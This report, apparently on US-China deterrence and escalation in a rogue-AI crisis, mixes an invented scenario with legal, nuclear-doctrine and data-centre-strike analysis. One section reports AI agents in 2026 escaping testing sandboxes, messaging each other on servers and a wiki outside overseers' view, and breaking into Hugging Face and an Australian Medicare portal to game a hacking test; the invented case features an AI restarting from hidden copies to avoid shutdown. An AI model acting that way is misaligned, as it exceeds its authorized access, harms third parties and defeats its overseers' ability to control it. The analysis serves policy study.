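# Deterrence and Escalation Between the United States and China in an AI Emergency

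## Why might the United States and China face a crisis over an AI system?

The United States and China might face a crisis in which both see an AI system as a danger, one considers destroying it by force, and the other warns against the attack. No such crisis has occurred, but the two countries are the main rivals in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and in 2026 the public learned that AI systems had broken into other people's computers without anyone telling them to.

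### An invented case

Suppose a large data centre is in a country that shares a land border with China. An AI model running there begins to ignore its operators' instructions. It breaks into outside computer systems, and when the operators shut it down, it restarts from copies they did not know about. The model is now a rogue AI, meaning a system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and that they cannot reliably stop. Loss of control is the event or process by which it became one. The country where the data centre is located is the host state, whether or not its government agreed to any of this.

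American intelligence analysts conclude that the model will soon copy itself to other countries. Officials in Washington draw up options ranging from a cyberattack to missiles to a nuclear weapon. Chinese leaders also fear the model, but they are more afraid of American weapons landing close to their border. They announce that China will respond to a strike on its neighbour as it would to a strike on itself, and American officials have to decide whether to believe them.

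This case is fiction. So are the exercises in which former officials and researchers act out AI crises, such as Intelligence Rising, a game that a reporter watched in Paris for *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, a TIME article from the second half of 2025. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, is a proposal, as are most ideas about how governments might limit AI or run an emergency line. The facts are the rivalry itself, past nuclear crises, the break-ins of 2026, and the two governments' agreement in September 2026 to establish a bilateral line for AI incidents. Threats of nuclear force over an AI system appear in proposals and fiction, but no government is known to have made one.

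### Three dangers that need different responses

Washington and Beijing could face a crisis over a controlled rival project, meaning an AI system that works exactly as its owners intend. American officials have been open about this fear. TIME quotes President Trump's foreword to the AI policy of July 2025, which calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The article also describes a belief among officials that the first country to build AI able to do almost any task better than a person might gain a way to take an adversary's nuclear arsenal offline. A state that expects this of its rival has a motive to act before the project is finished. Threats and bargains both make sense in this case, because whoever is in charge of the project can stop it or keep a promise to slow down.

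When a rogue AI is concentrated in a host state, as in the opening case, nobody holds that power. Threatening the operators achieves little if they already want to switch the system off but don't know how. That leaves physical measures: cutting the electricity, sending in police or engineers, or attacking the building. Each of these happens on some government's territory, with or without its consent, so the location of the machines matters a great deal.

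If a rogue AI had spread over many countries, destroying one data centre would leave copies running elsewhere, some of them perhaps in Virginia or Guizhou. Governments and cloud companies would have to find the copies and shut them down at about the same time, or the remaining copies could replace the lost ones. Neither the United States nor China could do this alone, because neither can search the other's data centres.

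An outsider may not know which of these dangers it faces, and a mistake could be harmful. If Beijing detects intrusions from a neighbour's data centre, they may come from a rogue AI or from an American operation that uses AI. Threatening retaliation can help deter the operation but has no effect on a rogue AI. The danger can also change during the crisis. If a concentrated rogue AI copies itself and becomes dispersed, a strike would accomplish much less, which gives anyone who favours a strike a reason to argue for launching it immediately.

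### Why a shared danger need not produce agreement

A rogue AI serves neither government. TIME reports that some scientists fear the winner of the AI race could be the AI itself. To work together against a rogue AI, Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on how urgent the problem is, whose fault it is and what to do about it.

Officials in the Biden and Trump administrations have disagreed about how urgent the risk from AI is. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, began a classified planning process in 2022 in which officials tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves in an AI race. He told TIME that he considered the darker view of AI risk "a distinct possibility". Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI policy, said that most people in that administration thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves,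 was overblown and unlikely. These remarks predate the incidents of 2026, and opinions in Washington may have changed since. But if American officials with access to similar intelligence could differ this much, American and Chinese officials with different intelligence could differ more. Such differences matter because a government that thinks it has three days to act will consider options it would refuse to discuss if it had three months.

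Blame is harder to agree on because the country at fault could be expected to pay for the damage. Suppose an American company trained the model in the opening case and a local firm ran it on rented machines. Beijing would say that Washington had released the danger and now wanted to bomb one of China's neighbours to contain it. If the developer were Chinese, Washington might suspect that Beijing was protecting a valuable asset and calling the incident an accident. Each government would have reasons to doubt the other's technical account, even if it were true.

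The United States and China could disagree about how to stop an AI system even if both sincerely feared it. Both would suffer if the model escaped, but China would suffer far more than the United States from a remedy that caused fallout, drove refugees across its border and devastated a neighbouring country. Beijing could reasonably prefer a slower method with a higher risk of failure, or insist on using its own forces, and Washington could just as reasonably find either choice unacceptable.

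### The vocabulary of threats

Strategists have a set of terms for such confrontations, and the opening case supplies an example of each.

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. Beijing's warning is an attempt at deterrence, and Washington can comply by doing nothing. Compellence means using a threat to make another state start or stop doing something. Washington would be using compellence if it gave the host government 48 hours to cut power to the data centre or face a strike. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the target has to give way publicly and by a deadline. In this case, the host government might also be willing to comply but unable to.

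A red line is a stated limit, together with a warning of a serious response to anyone who crosses it. Beijing has drawn one around its neighbour's territory but has not said whether a cyberattack or commando raid on the data centre would cross it, so Washington may guess wrong. Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict. The conflict would escalate if, for example, an American missile killed Chinese engineers at the site and China shot down the next American aircraft to approach. Two nuclear powers would then be firing at each other, even though both wanted to get rid of the AI system.

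Attribution means establishing who or what caused an attack or incident. To justify a strike, Washington must first show that the intrusions come from the model in the host state and that no government is directing the model.

Governments make all of these threats against each other. China can deter the United States, but neither may be able to deter a rogue AI. Deterrence requires a target that knows about the threat, cares about the consequences and can hold back, and nobody can assume that a rogue AI meets these conditions.

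### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, attribution and control both failed on a small scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarizes a longer technical report by the company, is a first-hand account of the July case. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) that were supposed to have no internet access. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents that were stuck on these began to look for answers elsewhere.

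During training runs in May, agents found ways onto the internet and began leaving one another messages on an internal server. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. When a security incident occurred on that server on July 5, the people who handled it did not understand the significance of the messages. They rebuilt the server, unintentionally erasing the messages, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. On July 11 they ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, and over the following days they reached dozens of its servers. The agents were trying to improve their test result, but according to OpenAI they did not succeed, because the company's version of the test did not check for what they were trying to steal.

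Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and it discovered its role the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's presentation at a security conference, the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked. OpenAI then stopped the test runs and quarantined the model. Even with its own logs, OpenAI took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to identify its own agents as the intruder.

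Outside checks on this account are limited. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. A later Fortune article (2026) noted that the review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A foreign government trying to find out what happened would depend heavily on the records of the company at fault.

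The Australian case came earlier and took longer to surface. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On June 18, American time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

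OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing past runs. It told Australia on September 10, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff at the agency in charge of Medicare first saw the email the following afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent. By then the government had failed to notice the intrusion for three months, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

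An AI agent can thus enter a foreign government's computers without either government knowing and without anyone at the developer intending it. OpenAI agents also used a German wiki to exchange messages, an episode OpenAI discussed publicly only after a Reuters story, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said then that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. In Australia, an American ally, the incident led to a parliamentary inquiry and an apology from OpenAI. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports. Had the portal belonged to a Chinese ministry, twelve weeks of silence from an American company would have looked much like espionage, and a late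 email would have done little to persuade Beijing otherwise.

These incidents nevertheless fall far short of the opening case. Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In comments to the Science Media Centre, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objected to the phrase "going rogue" for the Hugging Face attack because it suggests a system with a mind or motive of its own. This report's definition of a rogue AI does not require a motive, but it does require that the people responsible cannot reliably stop the system. The evidence on that is mixed. The July 5 clean-up failed, but the staff who carried it out did not know what they were dealing with. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it stopped the runs. The company claims that its present monitoring would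 have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is plausible, though it made the claim with hindsight.

In response, Albanese announced in November that his government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require AI companies to report such incidents and allow a new regulator to penalize them, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. This plan depends on the company still being able to switch its model off. The opening case would require a model that kept running after its developer tried to stop it, and that did so much damage that a government preferred attacking another country to waiting. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has described anything like that.

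## Could a military strike stop a dangerous AI?

A military strike could destroy the data centre where a dangerous AI runs, but the AI would survive if a usable copy existed elsewhere. An AI model consists of files, mainly its weights (the numbers set during training), and files are easy to copy. A copy can sit on a disk for months and run again once it has enough chips and electricity. AI companies already run their leading models in several data centres, so copies may exist in other countries before anything goes wrong.

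How thorough an attack must be depends on its aim. A preventive attack on a rival's AI project might succeed by delaying it a year, whereas a strike on a rogue AI could fail if even one copy survives.

The main reason to discuss nuclear weapons is that a rogue AI might spread. A nuclear explosion high above the ground might disable computers across a continent, whereas conventional missiles can only destroy chosen buildings. A government might also consider using a nuclear weapon against a single data centre if it were too deep underground for conventional bombs to reach. No country has tried either kind of nuclear strike, but conventional attacks on data centres have now happened.

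### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed close enough to an AWS site in Bahrain to damage it. The United States and Israel had just attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. According to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

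Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the AWS site in Bahrain because of American military work there, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The American military does use AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* notes that the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. The attacks are the best available evidence of what happens to a data centre and its contents when weapons hit it, although Iran was not trying to stop a rogue AI.

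The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region went offline (a zone is a group of data centres that AWS keeps separate so that one failure does not spread). AWS confirmed that the strikes disrupted about 60 of its services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, payment systems, and ride-hailing and food-delivery firms had outages.

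The disruption lasted for months. On March 24 AWS acknowledged new problems in Bahrain after further drone attacks, Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, taking the whole Bahrain region offline. On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

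AWS began advising customers to move their work to other regions after drones hit the first Bahrain zone in March, and most did so before the region failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The drones permanently destroyed machines and some data, but much of the software was running elsewhere within weeks. A rogue AI would not have AWS's help and would need to find scarce chips. But it might move faster than AWS's customers did, and it could have copied itself before the first strike.

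The UAE's response to Iranian attacks may make any future strike harder. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Emirati authorities are revising their plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). The project will probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of one 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and placing the most sensitive facilities underground or inside mountains. Iran's armed forces had threatened the campus by name in an April video. The redesign is based on anonymous accounts and remains unconfirmed, and G42, the Emirati company in charge of the project, says that work is progressing as planned.

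If other governments do the same, an attacker will face more sites, including some that conventional bombs can't reach, and the case for using a nuclear weapon will seem stronger. A host state that wanted to switch off a rogue AI would also have more places to search. The Gulf attacks are poor evidence on whether striking a data centre would start a war, because a war was already under way.

### Missiles, power cuts and the host state

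Before ordering a conventional strike on one data centre, the United States would have to know that the AI was running there, and not in a rented hall across the city that routed its traffic through the data centre. It would also have to know that no copies existed elsewhere, which is much harder to establish because a copy that isn't running sends no messages to intercept. An explosion could also destroy the site's records, which might have shown where the copies went. The Hugging Face break-in was slow to trace even with such records intact.

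Cutting the electricity requires knowing the AI's location, as bombing does, but a mistake does less harm because it causes an outage, whereas bombing the wrong building may kill people. The backup generators have to stop too. The AI's files remain on the disks, so investigators can examine them, but the AI could also restart when the power returns. Cutting the network connection leaves the AI running but prevents it from sending out more copies, so it is most useful early, while analysts still believe the AI is in one place. Neither measure affects copies that have already left.

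Local authorities can do both without weapons. After the March strikes, a power cut made because of the fire risk shut down services in the UAE, and AWS needed permission to restore power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). A foreign government would have to use a cyberattack or sabotage. Either might also black out the surrounding area, and Beijing could mistake it for the start of a larger attack on its neighbour.

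The host state can begin with less information than an outsider because it can gather the rest. Its police can enter the building, question the staff and order cloud companies to hand over their records. China would also have little reason to retaliate if no foreign forces took part. But the host state has no authority beyond its border, so other governments would have to deal with copies abroad. Even at home, being willing to stop the AI may not be enough, as the operators in the invented case found.

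A foreign strike is the best choice only in narrow circumstances. If Washington knows where every copy of the AI is, it can usually ask the owners of those machines to switch them off, and a missile won't help it find copies it hasn't located. A strike makes most sense when the only copy is at a known site, there is very little time, and the host government refuses to act or has lost control of the site. But a government that refuses Washington's request may be counting on Beijing's protection, which would make this one of the most dangerous strikes to carry out.

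A nuclear weapon would add little to a conventional strike. It might destroy a data centre inside a mountain that conventional bombs could not reach, but such a site still depends on outside power lines, fuel deliveries and network cables, which are easier to cut. If copies of the AI were running in another country, a nuclear strike on the first site would do no more to stop them than a conventional missile, and it could spread fallout over neighbouring countries.

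### Options for an AI that has spread

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American think tank RAND, examined how the United States could respond to a rogue AI in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumed that the AI had spread worldwide or soon would, and that it was an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the American government. He considered only options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about this kind of emergency, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

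Extreme measures dominate Vermeer's paper because he considered only responses that could work on a global scale. He left out power cuts at particular data centres because they are local, and missile strikes on power and computing infrastructure because a first look suggested that they would be difficult to carry out globally. His findings therefore do not cover a strike on a single site. He writes that where specific targets are known, other responses would probably be better than a nuclear one.

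One option Vermeer considers is shutting down the internet so that the AI could not copy itself further and its copies could not coordinate. The companies that carry most of the world's traffic would all have to stop at about the same time, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Washington has more influence over the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers are American. But many networks store copies of the directory, and Vermeer estimates that most lookups would begin to fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

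Physically disconnecting the internet is harder still. More than 1,000 exchange points link networks to one another, and companies have laid or planned over 600 undersea cables. Disabling the busiest of these could disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer expects that networks would reroute the data. Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. People would have to hunt for the copies without the internet, and financial systems, public safety services and industrial controls would also lose access to it.

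He thinks specialized AI programs are more likely to work, though they remain speculative. Some would use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and others would find and delete the AI itself. A program capable of defeating the rogue AI might need so much independence that its makers could lose control of it too. It would also have to enter computers in China, where officials who found American software spreading through their networks would have to decide whether to believe it was there to help.

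### Could a nuclear pulse disable the AI?

The nuclear option in Vermeer's paper is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). A nuclear explosion high above the ground releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and their motion produces a pulse that reaches the ground. Wires and metal parts act as antennas, and the sudden voltage can interrupt or destroy the electronics connected to them. At the standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long would receive 500 volts. A slower part of the pulse acts on long power lines and can damage the electricity grid.

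The best-known evidence comes from Starfish Prime, an American test on July 9, 1962. The United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and hundreds of streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away. In *Did high-altitude EMP cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident*, Charles Vittitoe of Sandia National Laboratories later examined one of the failed circuits and concluded that the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) had caused the damage. He also concluded that the circuit's angle to the pulse helped explain why it failed when most others did not. National Geographic reports that the test also created an artificial radiation belt around the Earth. At least six satellites failed in the following months, including Britain's first. A similar explosion today would endanger Chinese satellites wherever its target was.

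Specialists still disagree about what a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would do to modern equipment. Gibson's *EMP* (2024) reports that Randy Bos, a weapons physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, believes most devices would survive and most people would at worst have to restart a computer or phone. Power Magazine reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, which electric utilities support, found in 2019 that a pulse could cause a regional blackout but not a nationwide grid failure.

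The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that relying on this finding would leave the American grid without effective protection. EPRI's own expert, Randy Horton, cautioned in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that the institute had studied only the transmission system, whereas a real pulse "would hit everything". Both views are discouraging for anyone hoping to use HEMP against an AI. Many of the AI's computers would keep working if Bos is right, and if the pessimists are right, the pulse would also disable the power and communications that people need to fight the AI.

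Vermeer sets out four conditions for HEMP to be viable. The first is that the pulse must do enough damage to the computers or their power supply. He doubts that anyone can confirm that it would without setting off a real weapon. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field's strength to a tenth, and large computing facilities may be shielded at least as well as ordinary buildings.

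The second condition is having enough weapons. A single explosion could affect more than 1 million square kilometres, but most of that area would receive a weak pulse. A strong pulse, above 75 percent of the peak, would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. These numbers are rough because he read the areas off a figure in a 2010 engineering study. Even if they are off by half, the operation would be an unprecedented nuclear bombardment.

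The pulse would cross borders. If the wider affected area were a circle, it would extend about 560 kilometres from the point below the explosion. In the invented case, a single weapon aimed at the neighbour's data centre could therefore send a pulse deep into China.

Vermeer's third condition is that the attack must harm the AI more than it harms people's ability to survive and respond. He expects "massive collateral damage", especially to electricity supplies, though he gives no estimate of deaths or costs. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover first and face people who had crippled their own power grids and communications.

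The last condition is that other nuclear powers must not respond with their own nuclear weapons. Vermeer argues that, without communication between governments and a credible explanation of its purpose, a HEMP attack would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". Officials in Beijing would see American nuclear weapons exploding in space while their own electronics failed, possibly including the equipment they needed to find out why. The detonations would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, so Chinese leaders would have to decide after each explosion whether they still believed Washington's explanation.

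## What does it mean to treat a nuclear strike as an act of war?

A government that calls a nuclear strike an act of war is claiming the right to go to war over it. The phrase is political and doesn't commit the government to a particular response. It can call something an act of war and then only protest, or start a war without using the phrase. The legal questions are different, and some of the answers would favour Beijing in the hypothetical case, even though the bomb would not fall on China.

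### What the UN Charter allows

The United Nations Charter, which contains the main rules on force between states, does not use the phrase "act of war". Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force against another state, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, but China and the United States can each veto the authorization. Under Article 51, states also keep the right of "individual or collective self-defense if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defense means helping another state that has been attacked.

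"Armed attack" is usually considered narrower than "use of force". In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. An American cyberattack that cut power to the data centre might therefore be illegal without giving anyone the right to respond with missiles. A nuclear explosion on a country's territory would be an armed attack by any definition, unless that country had agreed to it.

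Washington would also claim self-defence, and would need to show that the United States had suffered an armed attack. Reading files on a government server, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia, is not an armed attack. If a rogue AI shut down power stations and killed people, that might qualify, but lawyers disagree about whether anyone other than a state can commit an armed attack, and the cases they argue over involve human fighters. Some lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but the American analysts in the invented case fear that the model will copy itself to other countries, which would not be an attack. A preventive attack on a danger that may grow has the weakest legal basis.

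The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat of force is lawful only if carrying it out would be lawful. Beijing could therefore lawfully warn that it would help defend a neighbour against an unlawful attack, provided its response was necessary and proportionate. The court could not decide in the same opinion whether a state could lawfully use a nuclear weapon when its survival was at stake. An American president who believed that a rogue AI threatened the country's survival would probably rely on that unresolved question.

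### If the host state consents, or cannot act

The host government's consent would change the legal position more than anything else. A state may invite another to use force on its territory, so an American missile fired at the data centre with the government's agreement would not be an attack on that country. Beijing would also lose its claim to collective self-defence, which requires a victim state that considers itself attacked and asks for help. Both Washington and Beijing would therefore have a reason to win over the host government or pressure it. If Washington obtained consent by threatening to strike within 48 hours anyway, Beijing could argue that the consent was invalid.

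A host government can consent to nuclear damage to its own country but not to China. If fallout drifted over the border, or a HEMP attack disabled Chinese hospitals, China could claim to be a victim itself and would not need a request from anyone.

Suppose instead that the host government refuses, or has lost control of the site. American officials could turn to a doctrine that permits self-defence on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks launched from there. The United States invoked this doctrine in September 2014 to justify air strikes against Islamic State in Syria. Defenders of the doctrine argue that a country should not have to endure attacks just because the attackers operate from a weak state. States already have a duty not to let their territory be used to harm others, and defenders say a government that cannot meet this duty has little basis for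 insisting that nobody else act.

Opponents of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, including the governments of Mexico and Brazil, answer that the UN Charter contains no such exception to its ban on the use of force. The state that is struck may not have attacked anyone, and the state that strikes it decides for itself whether it was unable to control the threat. In practice, strong countries would apply the doctrine to weak ones. A foreign air force is very unlikely to bomb Virginia because American regulators failed to control an AI model there.

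A government that cannot stop a rogue AI fits the word "unable" well. But those who accept the doctrine still require that force be necessary and proportionate. If the host government lacked engineers, Washington would have to explain why it had not offered some before striking. A nuclear strike would be even harder to justify when cutting the power and network cables might do as much. The doctrine gives Washington an argument for a limited conventional strike during an attack that is already killing people, but very little support for a nuclear one. Beijing would be unlikely to accept either.

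### Kennedy's warning over Cuba

When the target is a third country, Beijing's threat becomes extended deterrence, a threat to respond to an attack on someone else as if it were an attack on oneself. In the best-known example, on October 22, 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the American navy would stop ships carrying weapons there. Leaders can also deliberately avoid calling something an act of war. Kennedy called the navy's action a "quarantine", according to Milestone Documents' *Report to the American People on the Soviet Arms Buildup in Cuba*, though it was a blockade, which is traditionally an act of war.

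Kennedy then said what would happen if anyone fired the missiles. His wording is in Teaching American History's *Speech Announcing the Quarantine Against Cuba*.

- **Trigger:** "any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere".
- **Attributed author:** the Soviet Union, whoever had pressed the button.
- **Promised response:** "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union".

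Under Kennedy's policy, a missile launched from Cuba that hit Venezuela would also count as an attack on the United States, which made the threat extended deterrence. Because he held the Soviet Union responsible for any missile launched from Cuba, Moscow could not fire from there and blame Fidel Castro, and it had a strong reason to keep the missiles under its own control. Elsewhere in the speech, Kennedy called on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to remove the missiles, which was compellence.

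Beijing's warning in the invented case has the same structure. China promises to respond to a US strike on the neighbour as it would to a strike on itself. The attacker would be easier to identify than in 1962 because few states could deliver such a strike and Washington would probably announce it.

However, it would be a mistake for an American president to copy Kennedy's rule and declare that any attack by an AI running in China, or in a country China protects, will count as an attack by China. Kennedy could use the launch site to infer who was attacking because the missiles were Soviet and had Soviet crews. A rogue AI's location reveals who owns the building and the chips, but not whether anyone there ordered the attack or could have prevented it.

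### What China has promised

Declaratory policy is what a state says publicly about when it would use force, especially nuclear weapons. China's policy is short. In the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office (2025) repeated the country's no-first-use pledge, which is that it will not be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". It also promised unconditionally not to use or threaten to use them against countries without nuclear weapons or against nuclear-weapon-free zones. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years.

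China has promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries, so if a rogue AI were running in Vietnam or Japan, China could not use a HEMP weapon against it without breaking that promise. Japan's alliance with the United States makes no difference, since the promise has no conditions.

Outside analysts are less sure of China's no-first-use pledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*, an older analysis, found the pledge hard to believe in certain situations. It also reported that some Chinese officials privately insist that a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would count as a nuclear attack. Under that interpretation, China could respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons without breaking its pledge.

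### What the United States has promised

American policy leaves more room. The second Trump administration has not published a nuclear posture review, in which new administrations normally explain when they might use nuclear weapons, and does not plan to. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In August, he and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, confirmed that the policy had not changed, according to Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

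The 2018 review is therefore the text that counts. *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) summarizes it in a James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection of official statements by the five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes. The United States may use nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. These circumstances can include a major non-nuclear attack on the population or infrastructure. The Arms Control Association described cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as one case in which the review contemplates first use.

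An AI that was taking down the American power grid would fit this description, though nobody wrote it with a rogue AI in mind. But in the same review, the United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with their non-proliferation commitments. Of China's 14 land neighbours, only Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons. If the data centre were in one of the other ten, and that country was keeping its commitments, an American nuclear strike there would break the American promise, regardless of what China has promised.

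In its 2018 review, however, Washington reserved the right to adjust the promise as technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack developed. Britain has a similar reservation for emerging technologies with an impact comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons. Neither government has said that AI is such a technology. If Washington said so during a crisis, Beijing would probably take it as preparation for a strike.

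Colby's current review of nuclear strategy could make such a strike easier to contemplate. Liang writes that it will recommend more options for limited nuclear use, which probably means more short-range, lower-yield weapons. Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* reports that Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley object because leaders may see such weapons as more "usable". Liang reports Correll's answer that having more of them would make adversaries less inclined to use their own. Both men were talking about wars with nuclear-armed states, and neither mentioned data centres.

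### Would no first use still bind China?

Suppose the United States drops one nuclear weapon on a data centre in a neighbouring country, and China considers a nuclear reply. No official Chinese text covers this case, so any answer is an inference.

Whether China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would still restrain it depends on what "first" means. It could mean the first use in the conflict by anyone against anyone, in which case the United States would have gone first and the pledge would no longer restrain China. It could also mean that China will not use nuclear weapons until someone has used them against China. A Chinese nuclear missile fired at an American base would then be the first nuclear strike between the two countries and would break the pledge.

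The rest of the white paper fits the narrower reading better. It describes the strategy as self-defensive and says the weapons are meant to deter nuclear use or nuclear threats "against China". It also says China has "never provided a nuclear umbrella for other countries", meaning a promise to protect them with its nuclear weapons. By contrast, Russia's published doctrine, which the James Martin Center reprints, lists the use of nuclear weapons against Russia "and (or) its allies" among the conditions for a Russian nuclear response.

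A little evidence supports the looser reading. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) points out that China has begun to describe its nuclear forces as safeguarding "overall global strategic stability". A determined official could use those words to justify a wider role, but they are vague and appear next to the sentence about the umbrella. In 1995 China also promised to seek help through the Security Council for any non-nuclear state that suffered a nuclear attack. That is a promise of diplomacy and aid, and an American veto could block most of it.

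The pledge probably still binds China if all the harm falls on the neighbour, but it may not if the strike is close to the border. Chinese officials have argued that conventional bombs can amount to a nuclear attack, so their government could easily say the same of a nuclear explosion that spread fallout over Yunnan. American planners would be unwise to count on the pledge for a strike that close.

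This also exposes a problem in Beijing's own warning. China would answer a nuclear strike on itself with nuclear weapons. If it promises to treat a strike on its neighbour the same way, it is offering the nuclear umbrella it says it has never provided. Chinese leaders could avoid this contradiction by threatening a conventional response, which their no-first-use policy allows, such as an attack on the ship or base that launched the weapon.

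### Which neighbours are covered?

China has a treaty obligation to defend North Korea. Lee (2016), in *China-N. Korea defense treaty*, calls the agreement China's only formal military alliance treaty that has not been rescinded. Under the *Treaty of Friendship, Co-operation and Mutual Assistance* (The World and Japan Database, 1961), if an attack by any state leaves one party "involved in a state of war", the other must "immediately render military and other assistance by all means at its disposal".

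Read literally, "all means" now includes nuclear weapons, but China had none when it signed the treaty in July 1961 and did not test one until 1964. The treaty also requires a state of war, and Chinese officials could argue that a single American missile hitting a single building had not yet created one. The Wilson Center stresses that the duty applies only when the other side has been attacked, a distinction that mattered in the 2017 crisis over North Korea's missiles. It also notes that the treaty has no end date. President Xi Jinping marked its 65th anniversary in July 2026 by calling it an important "political and legal foundation", according to Xinhua's *Xi, Kim exchange congratulations over 65th anniversary of China-DPRK Treaty of Friendship* (2026).

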